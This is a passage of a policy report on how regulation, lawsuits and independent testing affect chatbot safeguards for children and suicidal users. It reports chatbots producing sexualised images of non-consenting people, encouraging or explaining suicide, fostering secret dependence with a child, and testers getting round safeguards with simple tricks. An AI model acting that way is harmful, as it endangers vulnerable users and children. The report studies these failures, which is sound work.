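Character.AI's response comes closest to an effective fix. The company announced its worldwide teen ban 13 days after the notice, but it also faced lawsuits and pressure from American officials. The age checks it introduced for Australian users in early 2026 are better evidence that regulation mattered. New Australian codes were about to require companion chatbots to stop producing sexually explicit material or use age assurance to keep children away from it. The codes also require crisis information, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5m from a company that breaches a direction to comply.

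Chai's paywall probably keeps out some children who have no bank card, but it is also how the company makes money, and a child who pays still gets a companion. Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia works without any action from parents, but it also cut off Australian adults and left the product unchanged for children in every other country.

The withdrawal also affected few children. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and found that 5% had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. The last two figures are very rough because they represent about eight and six children. General-purpose chatbots reach far more. In the same survey, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. About 43% of all the children had used one for purposes such as discussing their feelings or getting health advice, compared with 8% who had used a companion app.

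eSafety's findings rest on the companies' own answers. They are good evidence of missing safeguards, because a company has little reason to invent a failure, but weaker evidence that the safeguards added later work.

### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

Almost three years earlier, on 2 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority (the Garante) ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' personal data. Replika had no age verification, and the Garante was concerned about sexual conversations with minors and the app's effect on emotionally fragile people.

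That month, Replika companions around the world began refusing erotic role play, which left some users distraught. Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of Replika's maker, Luka, said this had nothing to do with the Italian order. If the order did prompt the change, it mostly affected people outside Italy. In March the company restored the feature for adults who had joined before February.

Luka also introduced age checks, and in June 2023 the Garante suspended its order subject to conditions. But when it fined Luka €5m in 2025, two years after the order, it found that Replika's age verification, one of the main problems it had identified, was still deficient.

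The order against ChatGPT was more about data protection than dangerous conversations. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. It returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italians also had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

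The right to object gave people some control over their data, though they had to fill in a form to use it. The age screen did little to keep children out, because an eleven-year-old could click through it. None of the changes affected how ChatGPT answered someone who was thinking about suicide.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15m fine against OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge ruled on jurisdiction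 without examining the alleged breaches. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads. OpenAI had no European base when the investigation began but later set one up in Ireland.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT within 29 days to get back into the Italian market. Italy's fine came 20 months later and was later overturned. At least in this case, losing access to customers was a more effective threat than a fine.

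### Grok and the images of undressed people

In May 2025, reports began to appear that users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. By late December it had become a trend for users to reply to a woman's picture with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered image publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material. "At least" overstates the certainty of that number, which a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, extrapolated from a sample.

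X and xAI, the company that develops Grok, responded in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacts X | Only paying users can get images from Grok's public account |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Ofcom opens an investigation | No major change |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes on X |
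| 16–26 January | The Philippines blocks Grok, 35 US attorneys general write to xAI, and the EU opens an investigation | xAI promises the Philippines it will remove some tools |
| March | Investigations continue | Image tool on Grok's own site and app becomes subscribers-only |
| 11 June | Canada finds a breach of privacy law | xAI accepts some recommendations |

The first change was a poor safeguard because it mainly charged people for a dangerous feature, and non-paying users could still alter photographs through X's editing button or Grok's app. The restriction of 14 January did more. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X announced the restriction. They found that Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualised pictures, but the chatbot still made them in private.

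Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and said that the people shown had not consented. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%), including 31 in which the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January, it did so for 29 of 43 requests (67%), a drop small enough to be chance.

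ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request, so a fix was possible. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so the test did not cover those. Desmarais (2026) reports a separate analysis in which most of the Grok content from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence that the restriction failed, because Grok openly offered a "spicy mode" for adult material, and some of the people shown may have been imaginary.

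Regulators have been slow to reach decisions. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the January restriction but kept its case open. It had still not issued even provisional findings as of its 14 October update (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

Ofcom did find a different fault, which let X users who had not proved their age see pornography in some circumstances. X corrected it immediately after Ofcom raised it, which is unusually direct evidence that a regulator caused a fix. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without a finding or a fine. Resolving the issue this way probably got the fault repaired sooner, but it also means a company may lose little by waiting for the regulator to find a problem.

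Canada was quicker, with the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) taking five months to conclude that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports that the commissioner thought their later changes did not go far enough. Under Canada's federal privacy law, the commissioner cannot impose fines directly. In June, *Wired* reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

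X had already filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. According to Vergnolle, none of them assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child-abuse material as low risk. X seems to have complied symbolically, writing the required reports but leaving out the product that caused the scandal.

Private lawsuits came slightly too late to explain the first restrictions. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on 15 January, a day after the main change. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March and a British MP, Jess Asato, in June. X may have expected such suits, and it also faced public outrage. Still, official pressure is the more likely legal cause of the January changes, especially pressure from the blocks, which immediately lost Grok users. The three countries lifted those blocks within about three weeks. Malaysia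 did so on 23 January, and a few days later reporters in Britain and the United States could still get the images.

### The companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

No US federal law specifically governs companion chatbots, but California and New York have each passed a state law that does. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* summarises California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. New York passed its law earlier that year as part of the state budget.

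| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting such messages and referring users to crisis services |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | When a user could be misled, and every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At the start and at least every three hours, for everyone |
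| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to protect known minors | No rule |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law sets a maximum rate of dangerous replies, so a company could comply with either without making its chatbot safer. For example, a reminder every three hours is easy to check but doesn't help users in shorter conversations. California's law is stronger because it requires a protocol for preventing harmful content as well as for referring people to help, and because injured users can sue without waiting for an official to act.

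California's extra protections apply only to users the company knows are minors. This gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages, since they have fewer duties towards a child they take for an adult. OpenAI began estimating users' ages 19 days after the law took effect, so companies do not always act on this incentive, but smaller ones may be more tempted to.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because a chatbot has become better at detecting distress, because more distressed people are using it, or because it is referring more people who aren't in distress.

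No penalty or court judgment under either law seems to be public as of early December 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote to companion companies in November 2025 to say that the state's law was in force. The largest companies had little to change, at least on paper, because Character.AI had introduced crisis messages and time reminders in 2024 and OpenAI had break reminders by August 2025. Nomi, Chai and Chub AI told eSafety that they made no crisis referrals in the third quarter of 2025, so the two laws would have required changes from them if they served users in those states. State laws like these may therefore do more to bring careless companies up to a minimum standard than to improve the best-known chatbots.

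### The Federal Trade Commission and federal preemption

The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry on 11 September 2025 by sending orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from users' engagement. The orders did not require the companies to change anything. The commission issued them under its power to study an industry, which it can use without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

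The Federal Trade Commission does not appear to have published a final report on its chatbot inquiry yet, and one could take years. It ordered social media and video companies to provide similar information in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. An inquiry can still influence a company before it ends, as Character.AI's teen ban suggests. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, but its upcoming child-safety trial in New Mexico was probably the more urgent concern.

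The federal government has also tried to limit what states can require. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. It also called for a federal statute to override many of them. Congress does not appear to have passed one, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

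The order said that the proposed statute should leave state child-safety laws alone. That exception would help protect the parts of the California and New York laws that concern minors, but perhaps not the parts that protect adults. The White House has still intervened in child-safety debates, trying to stop Utah's bill in 2026.

### What the EU AI Act requires of consumer chatbots

A few rules in the European Union's AI Act apply directly to consumer chatbots, though most of the act concerns other products, such as medical software, or the developers of large models. Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses such as a user's age. Since August 2026 companies have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

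Two more rules took effect on 2 December 2026. One requires companies whose image, audio, video or text generators were on the market before August to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. The other, announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), bans systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

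*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the ban covers tools built for that purpose and also systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images, if those systems lack adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. This standard depends more on results than California's, which requires a protocol. A general-purpose chatbot that undressed people in two-thirds of attempts would struggle to meet it. But the ban on images of adults covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures that began the Grok scandal may fall outside it.

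The maximum fine is €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A nudification site with a turnover of €2m could therefore be fined at most €140,000. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the ban's first afternoon. The ten had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, commissioned the research, and one day is far too short to judge whether the ban works.

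Still, the only site that had apparently disappeared was governed by Estonian law, which suggests the ban may be harder to enforce against sites based outside the EU. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. If app stores and advertisers refused to deal with the sites, the sites might lose more traffic than they would from fines.

### Whether rules come too late or backfire

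Britain's Online Safety Act quickly fell behind AI chatbots. Parliament passed it in October 2023, after years of debate mostly about social media and search engines. In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the act does not cover a chatbot if users can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search the web and it cannot produce pornography. Such a chatbot could still discuss suicide methods with a teenager. The government said that month that it would close the gap.

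Vergnolle has almost the opposite complaint about the EU. She asks whether a new ban on nudification was better than vigorously enforcing existing rules, when the Commission had still not decided the Grok case under the Digital Services Act. The two complaints are compatible because Britain had a gap in its law despite an active regulator, while the EU already had a law that might have covered Grok.

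Australia partly avoided the lag. eSafety sent its notices under broad expectations that services should keep users safe. Because these expectations did not have to describe companion chatbots in detail, eSafety could question the companies before the specific codes applied to them. But broad duties are easier to satisfy on paper, so they work better for finding problems than for proving that a company has solved them.

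Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for free expression and an open internet, thinks some proposed rules would make matters worse. It objects most strongly to the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors. The group says the bill's broad definitions would shut under-18s out of almost every chatbot, including those they use for homework. Companies could then keep children out and leave their products unchanged, which would not help vulnerable adults. Public Knowledge would rather companies built a safer version for teenagers.

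The responses to eSafety support part of this argument. Chub AI left Australia and Chai began charging for access, and neither step required a safer companion. But Character.AI had already tried Public Knowledge's preferred solution, a separate model for teenagers, in 2024, and it ended open-ended chat for them a year later. A ban may be reasonable for companion apps until somebody shows that a teen version is safe, but a ban on general-purpose chatbots would deprive teenagers of much more.

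The group also warns that strict liability for developers would hurt small open-source projects, which cannot afford lawsuits that OpenAI could easily pay for. This is a better argument against certain liability bills than against regulation in general, because a regulator can set lighter duties for small developers.

### Speed, reach and persistence compared with lawsuits

Companies have made their first responses to regulators and lawsuits at similar speeds. X announced its main restriction on Grok nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, and OpenAI met Italy's conditions in 29 days. OpenAI's parental controls and Character.AI's teen model came about five and seven weeks, respectively, after the first suits. Regulators and courts take far longer to reach final decisions. Ofcom's case against X has been open for almost eleven months, and no suit over a chatbot death appears to have reached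 a verdict. The fastest measures were orders and blocks that barred a product from a country, which private plaintiffs can rarely obtain.

Regulators can also act against small companies more easily than private plaintiffs can. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has little reason to sue an app with few assets, but eSafety did not need an injured client to question Nomi and Chub AI. However, a small company can leave a country more easily than OpenAI can, and an anonymous website may ignore the regulator.

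Changes made for a regulator do not necessarily last longer than those made during a lawsuit. Replika's age checks, for example, were still inadequate after two years. It matters more whether a duty remains once the immediate pressure has gone. Character.AI's teen ban was voluntary in the United States, so whoever buys the app out of bankruptcy may be able to reverse it there. In Australia, a buyer that reopened the chats to children would still have to keep sexually explicit material from them and provide crisis information.

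## Independent tests of whether chatbot safeguards work

Much of the evidence on what chatbot makers changed comes from the companies' own announcements and answers to regulators. Independent testers check whether those changes work by opening an account as a teenager, or writing software that simulates one, and grading the chatbot's replies.

Some testers use the public app, with its filters and hidden instructions. Others connect to the underlying model through a programming interface (API). API tests are easier to repeat but may leave out some of the company's safeguards. Another AI model often grades the conversations, because people cannot easily read thousands of them.

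### Whether chatbots act on a user's age

OpenAI's age prediction is meant to find teenagers who register as adults. Testers for Common Sense Media's autumn 2026 review, *ChatGPT for Teens*, registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger teenagers. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched to its teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

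According to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026), OpenAI replied that the software deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. It said users get some extra protection in the meantime. A seven-day test cannot rule out a switch to teen settings on the tenth day. But two weeks is a long time for a child in danger, and wrongly giving an adult those settings for a few days would do little harm.

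Many models already behave more safely when they are told a child's age. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes KORA, a benchmark that covers 25 kinds of risk. On average, the models failed in nearly half of the scenarios. When testers told them the child's age, every model improved, by 26 points on average. Companies could therefore make their chatbots safer for children just by giving the models what they know about a user's age.

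The same project tested 11 apps through their ordinary interfaces, with software playing children aged 10 to 17. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that 47% of 1,144 conversations failed. Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a hotline disconnected since 2023. The testers also ran 22 checks on each app's design, such as its sign-up process and parental controls, and found that the settings looked safer than the conversations.

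In one test, a Character.AI chatbot promised a user presented as a lonely ten-year-old a secret bond that would never end, although the company had stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. The testers set up a child's profile only where an app required one, so Character.AI may have classified this user as an adult. They ran about 104 conversations per app, or four for each risk, so the results for any single risk are rough.

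### Parental controls and ChatGPT for Teens

Zhu tested ChatGPT's parental controls for the Family Online Safety Institute, using a simulated teen account (*Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*). Some safeguards worked, but Zhu found gaps in age assurance, delays in enforcement and exposure to risky content. A test with one account can show that a control sometimes fails, but not how often.

Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025, a month after OpenAI added parental controls. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the group rated leading chatbots an unacceptable risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the group rated ChatGPT as a whole unacceptable for under-18s. The lower rating does not prove that ChatGPT got worse, because the new review combined two earlier testing plans.

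The group's before-and-after comparison is more informative. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the five weeks before the launch and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both periods. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| What ChatGPT did in response to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
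|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

Common Sense Media emphasised that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made, but the earlier version had missed nearly as many (23%). Hotline referrals changed more, falling from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rising from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking questions that can reveal an emergency, such as whether the teenager felt faint.

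The group's clinicians still considered many of the answers sound, and ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role play. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. OpenAI says its own larger data show that more hotline information reached under-18s over the period, but outsiders cannot check this.

The sharpest dispute is over OpenAI's alerts to parents. Testers from Common Sense Media opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to a parent and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and then added this to its help pages. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and stood by its conclusion.

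Alerts did sometimes arrive on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after. After the launch, two came within an hour. The group thinks alerts depend on an account's history, which is plausible, but four alerts are too few to establish that. Its testers also found that a teenager could get around Quiet Hours, the times when a parent has blocked ChatGPT, by changing their device's time zone.

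Even reliable alerts would protect only families who link their accounts. When the product launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts and how often the system missed a crisis. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many teenagers the alerts protect.

A November 2026 test produced a harsher result. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the "Center for Countering Digital Harm" (apparently the Center for Countering Digital Hate) judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. Common Sense Media, by contrast, found that ChatGPT generally withheld instructions for suicide and self-harm. Percentages from different tests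 are not comparable, because testers who ask harder questions or define harm more broadly will find more failures. The Center says its research is helping Oregon sue OpenAI.

### Conversations about suicide

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison of companion apps with general chatbots. The researchers, most of whom work for a Singaporean government agency, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through public interfaces between May and July. Software simulated six users, including two teenagers. The simulated user was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half.

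An AI grader checked conversations for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide, explaining methods and discouraging contact with other people. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances of these behaviours.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
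| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Companion apps also referred users to crisis help far less often than general chatbots (5.4% against 82.9%). Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but still gave many harmful replies. A chatbot can therefore detect suicidal messages, as New York's law requires, and still make the danger worse.

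The gap between the better and worse chatbots widened when the person was explicitly planning suicide. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% when the person was thinking about suicide to 10.0% when they were planning it, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. These differences are large enough that a fair amount of grading error would not erase them. But the grader was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's product. Six experts approved the definitions of harm, but that does not show that the grader applied them correctly.

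In a separate test of Replika, Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, simulated nine people with problems such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. Even a low rate of harmful replies can mean that a large share of conversations contain one. If each reply in a 20-turn conversation independently had a 15.2% chance of being harmful, about 96% of conversations would contain at least one harmful reply.

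### What happens after a user refuses help

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). Each conversation began with a statement about suicide, and in 99.7% of them the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. A regulator that checked only the first reply would find almost no difference between these products.

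The scripted user then declined the help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

A chatbot can persist without giving good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply after a refusal. But chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This reply could comfort someone in distress or make them less likely to contact a person.

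The users had refused outside help, but only 2% of the chatbot replies that urged them to seek it asked what was stopping them. Suicide prevention training teaches people to address such obstacles. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models through an API without the instructions that consumer apps add, so the public versions may behave differently.

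### Distress that appears gradually

People often mention their problems in passing while asking about something else. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether chatbots detect these problems. They worked with mental-health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, the user asked for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg.

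The user also gave five signs of trouble, such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and withdrawal from friends. In one version all five came in the 21st message, while in the other they came one at a time, in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The rest of the conversation was identical, and an AI grader scored the chatbot's reply to the 21st message. Two support workers had set the minimum acceptable response for each case, and it was almost the same whichever way the user revealed the problems.

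The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations, including some with no signs of distress, in June and July 2026.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
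| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 fell from 59% to 3%, but the last column shows that it usually still suggested support. It failed mainly because the workers wanted a firmer response, such as telling the user to see a doctor or pausing the everyday task. Only the final reply counted, so a chatbot got no credit for suggesting help earlier. A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured the two Claude models, but it agreed closely with a researcher who scored 80 replies without knowing how the signs had appeared.

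These tests show that a safeguard can pass a single-message test but fail over many turns, though length alone does not explain the failures. GPT-5.5 did well in the 20-turn conversations of Liao and colleagues, where the danger was explicit, but badly in conversations of similar length where it was indirect. Although the two studies also used different interfaces and standards, indirect distress seems to be the harder problem, and laws that apply only once somebody expresses suicidal thoughts do not address it.

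A November 2025 report by Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory had already found that chatbots' performance "degraded dramatically" in long conversations, according to Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. OpenAI later added tests in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long exchange. These tests should find more failures than a fixed script, but outsiders still need to check the results. None of these studies reproduces months of daily use, which is how several people in the lawsuits used chatbots.

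### Safeguards that weaken in newer models

A company can fix a problem in one model and bring it back in the next. In KORA's tests, OpenAI's overall score rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. Scores also fell across three consecutive versions of Grok, while Anthropic's models improved steadily. KORA's overall score covers everything from cheating on homework to mental health, so readers cannot tell from a lower score which safeguard got worse.

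*CAREBench* (2026), which also tests child safety, suggests that OpenAI's next model recovered. GPT-5.4 failed 58% of its prompts and GPT-5.5 failed 21.7%. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%. The two benchmarks use different questions, so their scores can't be combined into one trend. But OpenAI's own tests also show uneven progress. The company reported that GPT-5.2 improved on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had scored lower.

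Nepal and colleagues tested five pairs of consecutive models, and in every pair the newer one stopped recommending outside help sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still recommended help after ten refusals in 55% of conversations, compared with 26% for GPT-6 Sol. Whether this made users less safe depends on what the chatbot did instead, and GPT-6 Sol still asked about safety in 97% of its replies after a refusal. The results do show that a chatbot's behaviour can change sharply without the company announcing that it has withdrawn a safeguard.

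A small fall in a chatbot's pass rate can also mean a large increase in failures. If the rate falls from 95% to 90%, the chatbot fails twice as often. Retesting each new model would reveal such increases, but somebody must be able to make the company act on a bad result.

### Whether products under more pressure perform better

The companies under the most pressure from lawsuits or regulators did not do best, though one might expect them to if that pressure were the main influence on safety. Anthropic did best in the suicide test, although none of the death suits described earlier names it and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry did not include it. OpenAI, which faces dozens of suits, came second. Character.AI's characters did worst, although the company had faced suits over deaths for longer than OpenAI.

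Grok and Replika also did badly. Regulators had pressed their makers, but mostly about other problems, such as sexualised images and age checks. A company can fix what a regulator is investigating without changing how its chatbot handles conversations about suicide.

This ranking cannot show that pressure fails. Dangerous products attract more lawsuits, so a sued company may perform badly even if the suit made its product safer. The pressures on the companies also overlap, and there are too few companies to separate the effect of pressure from differences in size, purpose and attitude to safety. For example, Character.AI sells relationships with invented characters, while many people use Claude for work.

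An even bigger problem is that nobody appears to have run these tests on Character.AI before the first death suit in October 2024, so its chatbot might have improved a lot and still be among the worst. OpenAI's large gain between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 fits the idea that lawsuits helped, because the Raines sued between those releases. But OpenAI had other reasons to improve, and its score then fell while more families were suing.

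### A test that could separate the causes

A better study would begin before the pressure it is meant to evaluate. Suppose a state passes a law that requires chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users from a fixed date. Researchers could then take these steps:

1. Publish the test plan, including which replies count as dangerous, before the results are known.
2. Open matching adult and teen accounts in that state and in several places without such a law. Use them for ordinary tasks for at least a month, so that delays in linking accounts or estimating ages do not distort the results.
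3. Run the same conversations every week, from six months before the law takes effect until at least a year after. Include explicit crises, gradual signs of distress, refusals of help and simple workarounds.
4. Keep some conversations secret and replace them regularly.
5. Have people and AI models from different companies grade the replies without knowing the date, place or product.

The analysis would compare trends in the different places, as the studies of malpractice caps did. About 450 independent conversations in each of the four groups (each place, before and after) would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in one place if nothing changed in the other. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 6,700 in each group. Software could run that many, though paying people to check a useful sample would cost more.

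This design would miss much of a law's effect if companies changed their products everywhere, as some did under Britain's Children's Code, because the state with the law would look no better than the others. Researchers could partly solve this by also testing chatbots the law does not cover and checking whether several covered companies improved their products just before the deadline. If only the covered products improved, and did so in every location, the law would be a likely cause.

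Lawsuits are harder to evaluate this way because nobody announces them six months ahead. Continuous testing of many chatbots would give researchers a baseline from before any lawsuit. They could then compare the defendant with similar companies that had not been sued. If a settlement bound a company only in some states, as Meta's did, researchers could make a stronger comparison between those states and the rest, unless the company applied the changes everywhere.

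Even this study would measure dangerous replies, not injuries. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that no system yet tracks the harm AI causes. Testing whether safer replies lead to fewer injuries would require records like those road-safety agencies keep on crashes, perhaps collected from hospitals and coroners who ask about chatbot use. Those records would need strict privacy rules, and collecting enough cases to detect a change in suicides could take years.
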